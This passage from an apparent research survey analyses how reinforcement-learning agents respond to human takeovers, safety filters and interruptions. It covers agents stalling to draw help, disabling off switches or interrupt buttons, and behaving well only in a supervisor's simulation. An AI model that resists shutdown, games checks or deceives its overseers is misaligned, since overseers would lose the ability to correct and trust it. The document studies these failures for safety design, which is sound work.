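| Pick up an object | 67% | 95% | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Pick and place | 55% | 70% | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Assembly | 10% | 62.5% | +0.060 | −0.152 |

Average success rose from 58% to 82.5%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. In an ablation on the insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without the correction to the critic, which suggests that the correction helps.

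The critic errors are harder to interpret because the recorded returns already include the human's rescue. In the example, a critic that valued the mistake at 0.73 would have an error of zero, although the robot would have earned nothing on its own. So HIL-SERL's positive errors understate the mistaken credit, and PACT's negative errors don't show that it removed all of that credit. HIL-SERL's success rates are also lower than the 100% its developers reported, possibly because the tasks, operators and training times differed.

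ReF-HIL, from Luo, Wang and colleagues, corrects the ranking of the actions without estimating what each would have earned without a rescue. It learns a reference action for each state from successful human experience, then trains the critic to rate the robot's actions just before each takeover below the reference action for the same state. In the example, if the reference action is the first step of the correct route, the mistake should be rated below 0.59 regardless of how fast the rescue was. Operators can also mark a state as unrecoverable, and the critic then learns to value it as a state from which the robot never succeeds.

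ReF-HIL succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of trials across five real tasks, while HIL-SERL, with the same demonstrations, never exceeded 16.7%. Removing ReF-HIL's changes to value learning reduced success on a cable-routing task from 95% to 46.7%. But this ablation removed both the guidance from successful human experience and the penalty for actions before takeovers, so it does not show how much the penalty alone contributed.

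### Leaving rescued mistakes without a label

When an episode includes both robot and human actions, it may be better not to judge the robot's earlier actions by the episode's outcome at all. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a vision-language-action model, a pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

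The method, HABC, trains one part of the critic to predict whether the robot will succeed from a given state. If a human took over during the episode, HABC gives a success or failure label only to the robot's steps after the last intervention. The robot learns to imitate the human's steps, which also help train a second part of the critic to estimate how many steps remain until success. HABC uses both estimates to decide how strongly the robot should imitate each step of its own successful attempts.

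In the example, the mistake would be labelled neither a success nor a failure, so its estimate would have to come from similar states in other episodes. Fang and colleagues' operators took over in about half of the failed attempts and completed the task themselves, which left no later robot steps to label. In practice, the rule therefore mostly excluded rescued attempts from the data for predicting success.

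Excluding attempts in which a human took over can make the robot look more capable than it is. Suppose the robot succeeds alone in 40 of 100 attempts, and a human rescues 30 of the other 60. Without the rescued attempts, the data contain 40 successes and 30 failures, a success rate of 57% instead of 40%. Treating every takeover as a failure, as *ROVE* does, avoids this bias but penalises the robot when it would have recovered by itself.

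Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks with a two-armed robot, which had to put a marker in a pouch, a bottle in a paper bag, and three items in a drawstring bag. Imitation alone gave success rates of 36%, 44% and 12%. An initial phase of HABC raised these to 60%, 78% and 22%, and the best versions after further training reached 92%, 88% and 38%. No experiment removed only the labelling rule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rule.

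### Keeping a bonus for corrections away from mistakes

*Q-OIL* adds a reward for human corrections, which could increase the credit given to mistakes. The bonus encourages the robot to explore actions like the human's without having to copy them exactly. But with a single critic, backups would also use the bonus to raise the value of the mistake that made the human step in. In the example, a bonus of 0.1 for each of the three rescue steps raises the value of the mistake from 0.73 to 0.97. A bonus of 0.5 raises it to 1.95, almost twice the reward for completing the task immediately.

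To avoid this, Q-OIL trains two critics with different targets:

- The task critic learns r + γQₜₐₛₖ(s′, a′).
- The optimistic critic learns r + b + γQₜₐₛₖ(s′, a′), where b is the bonus on steps the human controls and 0 on all others.

The robot's policy maximises the optimistic critic's estimates, with some added imitation of the human. Both critics use the task critic to value the next state, so a human action gets its own bonus but the bonus cannot pass back to the robot's earlier actions. This prevents the bonus from adding to the credit mistakenly given to those actions. The task reward can still pass back, so the mistake in the example could keep its value of 0.73.

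The researchers illustrate the problem with an agent that has to cross a 20 by 20 grid while a noisy expert sometimes intervenes. With one critic, the bonus spread to all the states the agent visited, and the policy got stuck. With two critics, the values rose toward the goal and the agent reached it.

They also varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on simulated robot-arm tasks. With two critics, success was stable across this range, but with only one critic, it fell as the bonus increased. This is good evidence that backing up the bonus harms learning. But the comparison gives success rates and not intervention rates, so it doesn't show whether robots with larger bonuses provoked more takeovers.

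On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, training with Q-OIL involved 17 takeovers, compared with 36 for a similar method without the bonus. Q-OIL then completed the whole task in 50% of trials, and the other method never did. The difference in the share of steps under human control was smaller, at 18.1% with Q-OIL and 25.2% with the other method. If the two training runs were about equally long, each takeover with Q-OIL lasted about 1.5 times as long. Even so, a robot that had learned to seek the bonus would probably have drawn more takeovers than one trained without it.

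*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which trains a robot hand, also keeps information about takeovers out of the critic. Its system predicts how likely a takeover is and uses the prediction only to train the policy. The paper argues that a bonus in the reward would pass through every backup and distort the value estimates. But the same backups can be useful when the added term is a penalty. HACO relies on them to discourage the early steps toward the road edge, which a prediction covering only the current action might miss.

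### Stalling as a way to get help

*Q-OIL* found that people tend to step in when progress stalls. A robot might therefore be able to get help by stalling, without making an alarming mistake.

Suppose the robot in the example stalls for nine steps, after which a person takes over and finishes in three. With a discount factor of 0.9, stalling is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. This is better than attempting the six-step route only if the robot's chance of completing it is below 53%. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Liu and colleagues used, delays matter less and the threshold rises to 89%. A penalty of 1 on the last step before the takeover would make the value of stalling negative in both cases.

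Stalling would probably benefit the robot less with real supervisors. *Q-OIL* fitted a model of when people intervene to data from eight participants. The model treats progress as stalled only if the estimated value of the current state is at least about 0.16 lower than it was nine steps earlier. By that measure, the robot would have to lose ground, not just stand still, to count as stalled.

Stalled progress was also only a modest predictor of takeovers. People intervened at 17.5% of the moments when the model predicted they would, compared with 8.4% for random guesses made at the right overall rate. Interventions left the arm further from completing the task 30.1% of the time.

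The participants' robots trained with HIL-SERL's method, which does not penalise takeovers, so a robot that did badly alone could have had an incentive to stall. But a robot that simply lacks skill would also stall before takeovers. Retraining the robots with a takeover penalty could have helped to distinguish these two explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

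## Spacecraft controllers that come to depend on a safety backup

People who supervise robots react late and differ in when they step in. A safety backup applies the same rule each time and can check every action before the agent carries it out. Hamilton and colleagues trained agents to dock a simulated spacecraft with such a backup running. One group docked in 92% of tests with the backup on and in 34% with it off. These agents needed the backup, but there is little sign that they had learned to provoke it. Agents trained with neither a backup nor a penalty for unsafe behaviour did no better when tested without the backup.

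### How a safety backup works

A spacecraft can be under its speed limit now and still be unable to brake in time as the limit falls. Backups therefore try to keep the system inside a smaller set of states than the limits allow, called a control invariant set. From any state in this set, some sequence of actions will always keep the system within its limits.

An explicit backup uses a formula for this set that engineers worked out in advance. An implicit backup simulates the agent's proposed action, then simulates its own controller taking over from the resulting state, and accepts the action only if the whole simulated path is safe.

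When an action fails the check, the backup can respond in two ways:

- A switching backup, which engineers call simplex, hands control to a simple controller written in advance. This controller is usually worse at the task but keeps the system safe.
- A minimally correcting backup, called an active set-invariance filter, carries out the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

The switching form leaves the agent alone until the last moment and then replaces its action completely. The correcting form makes smaller changes but usually starts earlier. Hamilton and colleagues tested explicit and implicit versions of both forms, for a total of four backups.

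Some researchers call such programs shields. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* distinguishes shields from safety filters. Engineers compute a shield from a simplified model with a finite number of states, but they define a safety filter directly on the original system, whose states are often continuous.

### What each kind of training records

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 experimental set-ups. A seed fixes the random choices in training, so agents with different seeds can learn different behaviour from the same set-up. They used two algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is on-policy, and soft actor-critic, which is off-policy. They tested each agent 100 times, both with the backup on and with it off.

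In the simplest task, the agent keeps a pendulum within about 57 degrees of upright. In the two docking tasks, one in 2D and one in 3D, the agent starts 100 to 150 metres from another spacecraft and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The backup enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres, so the agent has to do the last of the braking itself.

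The three ways of training with a backup differ in what they record when the backup acts:

- With no penalty, the data contain the action the agent proposed, together with the reward and next state that the backup's action produced.
- With a penalty, the data are the same except that the reward is lower, by 1 in the pendulum task and by 0.001 in the docking tasks.
- With corrected actions, the data contain the backup's action in place of the agent's, and there is no penalty.

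Recording only corrected actions keeps unsafe proposals out of the data, so the agent gets no direct evidence that they were bad. For comparison, Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents without a backup, with and without a penalty for breaking the safety limits.

### Docking with the backup on and off

The table gives results for PPO agents and the implicit switching backup. Interventions are the average number of steps per test episode on which the backup acted.

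| Training | 2D success, on / off | 2D interventions | 3D success, on / off | 3D interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, no penalty | 0.73 / 0.27 | 191 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 178 |
| No backup, penalty for speeding | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0 |
| Backup, no penalty | 0.92 / 0.34 | 137 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 153 |
| Backup, penalty | 0.73 / 0.46 | 108 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.001 |
| Backup, corrected actions | 0.02 / 0.00 | 456 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 705 |

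In 2D, agents trained with the backup and no penalty scored 0.92 with the backup on and 0.34 when the researchers switched it off. With the penalty, the drop was smaller, from 0.73 to 0.46. In 3D, the penalised agents succeeded about 90% of the time with or without the backup, and almost never triggered it.

The size of the penalties may explain this difference between 2D and 3D. A docking agent earns 0.0125 for each metre it gets closer, so the 0.001 it loses per intervention cancels the reward for only 8 centimetres of progress. Penalised agents also lose at least 0.1 for each step they spend over the speed limit, and an effective backup should prevent them from speeding.

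The test scores, which include penalties for both speeding and interventions, suggest that the backup limited speed well in 2D but badly in 3D. With the backup on, agents trained without a penalty averaged a return of 2.02 in 2D and −33.29 in 3D. The 153 interventions in 3D account for only 0.15 of that loss, so most of it must have come from speeding. The penalised 3D agents therefore probably trained under a speeding penalty about a hundred times stronger than the penalty for an intervention.

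Success rates can also hide dependence, because an agent can dock after speeding for most of the approach. With the explicit switching backup in 2D, agents trained without a penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the backup on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke the speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. Agents trained with a penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the backup off and sped on about one step per episode.

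Success dropped more when the minimally correcting backups were turned off. In 2D, agents trained with the explicit version and no penalty succeeded 96% of the time with the backup on and 23% with it off. With a penalty, the figures were 93% and 80%.

Recording corrected actions worked worst. With the explicit switching backup in 2D, agents trained this way triggered the backup on practically every step and never docked. The poor results may be partly specific to PPO, whose updates assume that the recorded actions came from the agent's own policy. Recording corrected actions does work in the filter-free method for teams of robots described earlier, which also trains the robots to imitate the filter.

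### Dependence without clear provocation

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes learn to depend on a backup, and that the random seed determines whether they do. They cite the larger spread in the scores of dependent groups. For success rates, however, the spread they report is what any set of yes-or-no results with the same average would give. The published averages don't show whether a success rate of 0.34 came from ten agents that each docked about a third of the time, or from three or four that nearly always docked and others that rarely did.

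They also found that agents trained with PPO came to depend on the backup more often than those trained with soft actor-critic. The docking tasks are weak evidence for this, because soft actor-critic agents docked in at most 11% of tests even with a backup on. The researchers note that the environments' designers chose the rewards with PPO in mind.

The first row of the table suggests a different reading of the 2D result. Even agents trained with neither a backup nor a penalty succeeded 73% of the time with the backup on and 27% with it off. Training with the backup raised success with it on to 92% and left success without it about the same, at 34%. So the agents trained with the backup had probably not lost an ability to dock alone. They had little reason to develop one, because the backup braked for them and they weren't penalized for speeding.

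The intervention rates don't suggest provocation either. An agent that had learned to provoke the backup should trigger it more often than one that had never encountered it. In 2D, the backup acted on 28% of steps for agents trained with the backup but no penalty, and on 30% for agents trained with neither. In 3D, the figures were 39% and 40%. The penalty removed almost all interventions in 3D, which would be expected if agents had been provoking the backup, but also if they had simply been going too fast.

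Intervention counts also depend on how cautious the backup is. The explicit correcting backup acted on 135 steps per episode for 2D agents that, with the backup off, broke the speed limit only about once per episode. Most of those corrections are therefore weak evidence of dangerous behavior by the agent.

The pendulum results give clearer evidence that dependence doesn't require provocation. Hamilton and colleagues trained the PPO pendulum agents with a discount factor of 0, so each agent learned to maximise only its immediate reward, and any later benefit of an intervention could not count. Agents trained on corrected actions still became dependent. They kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps when the backup was on, and it intervened about 28 times. When it was off, they kept the pendulum up for only 65 steps on average. The other two groups trained with the backup kept the pendulum up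 in every test and did not trigger the backup.

For the same reason, the success of those other groups is weak evidence about whether agents that plan ahead learn to provoke a backup. The docking agents did count later rewards, with a discount factor of about 0.99, but their penalties also covered speeding, so the experiments did not directly test provocation.

### When the backup stays on

Many systems are never meant to run without their backup, so a test with the backup off puts them in a situation that should not happen. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives the strongest argument that depending on the backup is harmless in such systems. The argument concerns a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if it keeps the system inside the largest possible control invariant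 set.

The filter makes any policy safe, so an agent behind it cannot do better than the best safe policy. The agent can match that policy because the filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged. This result requires that episodes start in a safe state and that the rules of the environment do not change, but it does not require a penalty for interventions.

The same reasoning limits what an agent can gain by provoking a perfect filter. If φ(s, a) is the action the filter carries out when the agent proposes a, then

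Q(s, a) = Q(s, φ(s, a)) ≤ max Q(s, a′)

where the maximum is over the safe actions a′. As with the robot teams, an unsafe proposal is worth only as much as its replacement, so an agent that has learned the best safe action gains nothing by provoking the filter. During training, though, the filter's action may be better than any the agent has learned to choose, much as a human driver's takeover can be worth more than a beginner's own driving.

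In the experiments, a simulated car had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. With a filter that simulated ahead before accepting an action, the car had no violations in training across five seeds, and its final return matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods without a filter.

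If the filter will stay on after training, training without it also hurts performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* added its filter to four-legged robots that had learned a touchdown game without one, using four training methods. In the version where both robots attack, the filter raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. These robots won 41% to 54% of their games with the filter, while robots trained with it won 76.5%. In the version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut the win rate of the best of the four methods from 68% to 46%.

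*FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter and a task policy together, also found that returns fell when the policy did not train through the filter. The same adaptation that helps an agent do well with its filter on may therefore cause it to fail an on-off test.

A controller can adapt to a safety filter without triggering it often. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a controller trained for a drifting car, whose filter made heavy corrections early in training and fewer later. An agent learning to provoke the filter would be expected to show the opposite trend, although the evidence comes from three example episodes.

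In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) made the backup a permanent part of the controller. Their agent chooses both a control action and how long to hold it before checking the system again. Longer waits reduce communication but let errors grow. If a prediction shows the system tilting too far, the backup substitutes its own action and the shortest allowed wait.

Each override subtracts 100 from the agent's reward. The reward for a single step is at most 18, even at the highest weight on saving communication, so an override cancels the reward from more than five perfect steps. It also shortens the next wait, which reduces the reward for saving communication.

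The best agents waited 1.45 to 3.51 times as long between updates as a standard method that picks the longest wait it predicts will be stable. The backup acted on 0.02% of steps for the pendulum, 0.04% for a pole balanced on a cart, and about 2% for a simulated quadrotor. Over a 50-second flight, 2% is three or four overrides, any of which might have prevented a crash.

When Haroon and colleagues trained without the backup or its penalty, the waits were 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter and the systems strayed further from their targets on two of the three tasks. This result supports using the backup in training. But they didn't switch the backup off for any agent that had trained with it, so the comparison doesn't show whether those agents depended on it.

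Their other results show that a permanent backup can end up doing much of the controlling. When saving communication was weighted heavily, some agents waited too long and triggered the backup repeatedly. At the highest weight, the backup was acting on about 12% of steps on average by the end of training, for both the cart and the quadrotor. The researchers avoided this by selecting the best version of each agent from earlier in training. When they fixed the pendulum's wait at 0.4 seconds and let the agent learn only the control action, the backup was effectively the controller, acting on 81% of steps.

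Changes in the environment can also increase reliance on the backup. A cart agent that had almost never triggered the backup triggered it on 14% of steps when the researchers reduced the masses by 30%. Every episode still finished safely. In ordinary tests, an agent like this would look independent of its backup, and it would need the backup only when conditions changed.

Even a permanent backup has to be good enough for the agent to rely on. Haroon and colleagues used a mathematical check to verify their backup, but the check failed for a more complex 3D quadrotor at the chosen timing. The trained agent never triggered the backup in their tests, so the backup's weakness did no harm there. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, robots committed violations in 10% of the games where both sides attacked, even though the filter was on throughout. The proof that a perfect filter doesn't reduce performance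 doesn't cover how an agent should behave when its filter can fail.

### Treating an intervention as the end of the episode

Some backups cannot stay on after training, for example because they need too much computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes a method for such cases, called SAILR, which makes interventions unattractive to the learner by hiding their benefits.

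SAILR compares the risk of the agent's proposed action with the risk of letting the backup act:

A(s, a) = R(s, a) − R(s, μ)

Here R is the estimated chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state, with later failures counting for less, and μ is the backup's policy. The backup takes over if A exceeds a threshold η. The rule therefore blocks actions that are more dangerous than the backup's, but not every action in a state that is already dangerous, where the backup may not help.

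After an intervention, the backup steers the real system to safety, but the training data contain only the agent's proposed action, a reward of −1, and a move to a state where the agent can earn nothing more. Because the data omit the backup's later actions, a successful rescue cannot raise the value of the action that caused it.

This sets V(s′) to 0 and c to 1 in the break-even condition, so an agent gains by provoking an intervention only if −1 is greater than the value of carrying on. Under SAILR's assumption that ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that can avoid interventions has a return of at least 0, so it never gains by provoking one.

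The assumption about rewards matters. If an agent lost 0.1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, continuing forever would be worth −10, so ending the episode for −1 would be better. Hamilton and colleagues added 5 to the pendulum reward to avoid a similar problem.

The agent must also always have some allowed action. Suppose it can earn 1 on each of five steps along a corridor that ends in a state where the backup blocks every action. With a discount factor of 0.99, it earns about 4.90 on the way and loses about 0.95 at the end, for a total of 3.95. If its only alternative is to stand still and earn nothing, it does better by entering the corridor and triggering the backup. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy never triggers the backup if every blocked action has an allowed alternative in the same state. Their rule guarantees this when the backup chooses from the same set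 of actions as the agent, because the agent's least risky action is then never riskier than what the backup would do. An external kill switch is not one of the agent's actions, so designers who use one need to check separately that an allowed alternative always exists.

They also prove two limits on how the agent performs after the backup is gone:

V* − V ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

F ≤ R₀ + min(σ + η, 2γ) / (1 − γ) + ε

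In the first, V is the agent's return and V* is the return of any comparison policy. P is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger the backup, with later interventions counting for less, and ε is how far training falls short of the best policy for the modified data. With a discount factor of 0.99, a comparison policy with P = 0.01 can beat the agent by at most 2 plus ε, out of a maximum possible return of 100. If the best policy would often trigger the backup, the guarantee is much weaker.

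The second limits F, the agent's own chance of failure, again counting later failures for less. R₀ is the estimated risk of following the backup from the start, and σ allows for errors in the risk estimates. With the same discount factor, even a threshold η of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the limit, so the guarantee is useful only if the backup is strict.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated robot that had to follow a circle within a restricted area, and on a two-legged running robot that had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR led to far fewer safety violations during training than methods that try to balance reward against a safety constraint. Without the backup, SAILR's agents earned returns on the running task comparable to those of a leading method of that kind.

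On the running task, one backup used a simple rule that predicted the height one step ahead. Agents trained with it had no violations during training but were consistently unsafe once it was removed. The researchers think the rule probably left some states with no allowed action, as in the corridor example. Agents trained with a backup that planned several steps ahead were consistently safe on their own.

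## Which learning rules ignore interruptions and which respond to them

SAILR stops agents from valuing a rescue by leaving the rescue out of the training data. Some learning rules don't need this editing, because overrides don't affect what they eventually learn. Orseau and Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that Q-learning eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it, and that Sarsa may not.

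Q-learning and HIL-SERL are both off-policy, but robot arms trained with HIL-SERL can still overvalue mistakes that lead to a rescue. This doesn't contradict the proof that Q-learning ignores interruptions, because the proof covers only interventions that replace the agent's action and only agents with unlimited experience.

### What safe interruptibility requires

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot loses reward each time, so it has a reason to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if it would never be interrupted again.

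They describe interruptions with three components:

- The initiation function I gives the probability that an interruption starts in the current situation, for example when someone presses a button or the robot nears a cliff.
- The interruption policy πᵢₙₜ chooses the agent's actions during the interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff.
- The number θ, between 0 and 1, limits how often the agent obeys.

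If π is the agent's own policy, the interrupted agent follows

θI(s)πᵢₙₜ(a|s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a|s)

When I is 1 and θ is 0.9, for example, the agent follows the interruption policy 90% of the time. An interruption therefore temporarily changes the agent's behaviour but not the rules of the environment.

A policy is safely interruptible if, for any rule I for when to interrupt and any policy πᵢₙₜ followed during interruptions, the probability θ that an interruption takes effect can rise towards 1 while the policy's return still approaches the best possible without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong compare these returns from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches. An agent that gives up reward to avoid or seek interruptions fails this test.

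θ has to start below 1 because an agent that always obeys might never find out what lies beyond the point of interruption. One schedule that works sets the chance of a random exploratory action to c/√n and θ to 1 − c′/√n, where n counts visits to the current state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance of exploring without interruption is then at least cc′/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent keeps trying every action.

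With c′ = 1, the agent disobeys 10% of interruptions after 100 visits to a state and 1% after 10,000. Another schedule, based on the logarithm of the total number of steps, takes about 22,000 steps to reach 10% with the same constant and more than 10⁴³ to reach 1%. A smaller c′ makes the agent obey sooner but explore more slowly wherever people interrupt it.

### The two update rules

Q-learning moves its estimate for an action toward

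r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all the actions available in the next state. Sarsa moves its estimate toward

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the agent carries out next. If someone overrides the agent, a′ is the override.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action A earns 1 and moves the agent to state 2, while action B earns 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, the agent can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing A gives a discounted return of 2, and always choosing B gives 1.8.

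Suppose both learners start with the correct values for a world without interruptions. Each state is worth 2, and the forced action is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Q-learning's target for A is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not an interruption follows. Sarsa's target for A is also 2 when nobody interrupts, but 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 when somebody does. If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa's average target for A is 1.75. Action B has a target of 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the Sarsa learner switches to B and stays out of state 2.

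Changing one term in Sarsa's update makes the algorithm safely interruptible. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, updates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the agent was forced to do something else. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe Sarsa learns the same values as Q-learning in the limit. They also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment. They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible.

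### When an override is worth seeking

In these examples the agent avoids interruptions. It would seek them only if they made the next state more valuable. Once random exploration has died out, Sarsa values arriving in a state at

θI(s′)Q(s′, aₕ) + (1 − θI(s′)) max Q(s′, a′)

where aₕ is the override. The override is one of the actions the maximum ranges over, so it can't be worth more than the maximum. A Sarsa agent with accurate values therefore never gains from an override, just as an agent that knows the best safe action never gains from a perfect safety filter.

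An agent that still makes mistakes can gain from intervention. In an invented example without discounting, one route leads to a tricky state where the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the agent picks the right one 70% of the time. A safer route is worth 0.80. Sarsa learns a value of 0.70 for the tricky state if the agent is alone, but 1 if a supervisor always forces the right action. The agent therefore learns to take the safer route when alone and the tricky one when supervised.

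Once Q-learning has learned what the right action is worth, it values the tricky state at 1 whether or not anyone is there to help, so it takes the tricky route either way. Its supervisor would have to step in 30% of the time, although the agent isn't seeking help. A high intervention rate is therefore weak evidence of provocation in an agent that ignores interventions.

An agent usually catches up with its supervisor through practice, but not if the supervisor knows something the agent can't observe. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) study simulated unmanned aircraft in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They point out that an onboard collision-avoidance system may detect hazards missing from the data a ground-based navigation policy receives. An override based on such information can be better than anything the agent could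 choose, however long it trains, so it could remain worth seeking.

### The button in AI Safety Gridworlds

Leike and colleagues tested whether agents learn to avoid interruptions in a small simulated warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Its route passes through a cell where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held until the episode ends. It can detour to a button that disables the interruption.

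With these rewards, the agent loses about 100 points in an interrupted episode and earns a little under 50 in a successful one, so pressing the button raises its average return by roughly 70 points.

A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy method related to Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

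Rainbow's result depended partly on which action its training data recorded. The researchers had to change their implementation so that it learned from the action carried out, not the one the agent proposed. During an interruption, the agent might propose moving left, but the environment made it move up, which kept it in the same cell. If the data had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left often fails there and would have had a reason to use the button.

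They also turned off n-step returns, a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up the rewards from several actual steps before using a value estimate. N-step returns bring back some on-policy behaviour, because what happens during an override counts directly toward the value of earlier actions. Wang and Wang's robot critic is the extreme case, because it learns from complete recorded returns.

Another approach is to train without a return. In *PARENTING* by Frye and Feige (2019), the agent learns to predict which of two actions or short clips of behaviour a human would prefer. They report that this solves the interruption problem and others in the gridworlds. But they replaced the human with a program that always gave perfect feedback, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when the supervisor makes mistakes.

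### Modified actions and four kinds of learner

Langlois and Everitt generalised the theory to any process that changes an agent's actions, including overrides, hardware faults and damage the agent does to itself. Their model, the Modified-Action Markov Decision Process, adds a function P(a | π, s) to the usual states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor. The function gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy.

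Because P depends on the whole policy, the model can represent a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other situations before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) diagrams the same process with a chance event between the agent's decision and its effect, which shows that the agent chooses before it can know whether it will be overridden.

Langlois and Everitt compare four learners:

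- Q-learning values the next state by its best action, so it ignores modifications.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the virtual policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and also ignores modifications.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action carried out. It takes account of modifications in later steps but not of any modification to the action it is choosing now.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, so they take account of every modification.

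Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications even though it is on-policy.

Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy to learn. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy always chooses action 3. As long as the policy sometimes chooses another action, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 and looks best. Once the policy always chooses action 3, the supervisor intervenes and the action's value falls to −0.8. A supervisor who tolerates occasional but not constant misbehaviour could keep such a learner from settling on a policy.

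In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and has a 10% chance of ending up in the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, and the agent receives −3.

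The table shows what each learner did in this experiment and in two gridworlds. In one gridworld, the agent can disable an off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions are random afterwards. The average rewards follow from the rules of the experiment and the behaviour each agent learned.

| Learner | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
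|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept getting caught and never adapted. Empirical Sarsa retreated to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw outside it. An honest agent would have averaged a reward of 1.8. Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the lowest reward are arguably the best to have, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

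In the whisky experiment, the Q-learning agent drinks because it values the next state as if it could still walk straight to the goal. Ignoring modifications makes the agent safe to interrupt, but it also keeps the agent from learning to avoid damage to itself.

Their experiments test only modifications that reduce reward, but a learner that responds to modifications can also learn to provoke ones that increase it. Suppose the supervisor normally blocked a real action worth 4, and carried it out only for agents it caught exploiting the simulation. Evolution strategies could then earn an average of 3.7 by cheating in simulation to get caught, compared with 2.7 by hiding the cheating.

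### Overriding an action and changing the world

In *Enter the Matrix* by Riedl and Harrison (2017), an ordinary Q-learning agent learned to disable a button used to interrupt it. The agent earns 10 for each step it spends on a blue cell and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walks around the grid and sometimes presses the button, which moves the agent away from the blue cell by remote control. If the agent reaches the button first, it can disable it.

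An agent that nobody interrupted scored 9,967 points in a trial of 1,000 steps. When interruptions began only after training, it scored 5,655 and left the button alone. When interruptions happened during training, it learned to disable the button and scored 9,945.

The theorem for Q-learning seems to rule this out, but the training data probably recorded the remote-control moves as consequences of the actions the agent chose. Q-learning would correctly learn from such data that an agent on the blue cell sometimes ends up somewhere else, and that disabling the button prevents this. If the data had recorded each remote-control move as the action taken, the agent should have ignored the interruptions.

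Designers can't always record an intervention in that way. Langlois and Everitt point out that this is possible only if the intervention depends on what the policy does in the current state. Some interventions also have no equivalent among the agent's actions. If a human picks up the warehouse robot, for example, none of the robot's own actions would have the same effect. Orseau and Armstrong's theory covers the case where the interruption policy makes the robot drive itself inside.

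The learning algorithm can also limit the choice of which action to train on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises designers to train the critic on the action carried out, because otherwise it would credit actions that never happened. But *Safety Filtering While Training* explains that on-policy methods have to store the action the agent proposed. These methods therefore learn to act in an environment that includes the safety filter, and the break-even condition applies.

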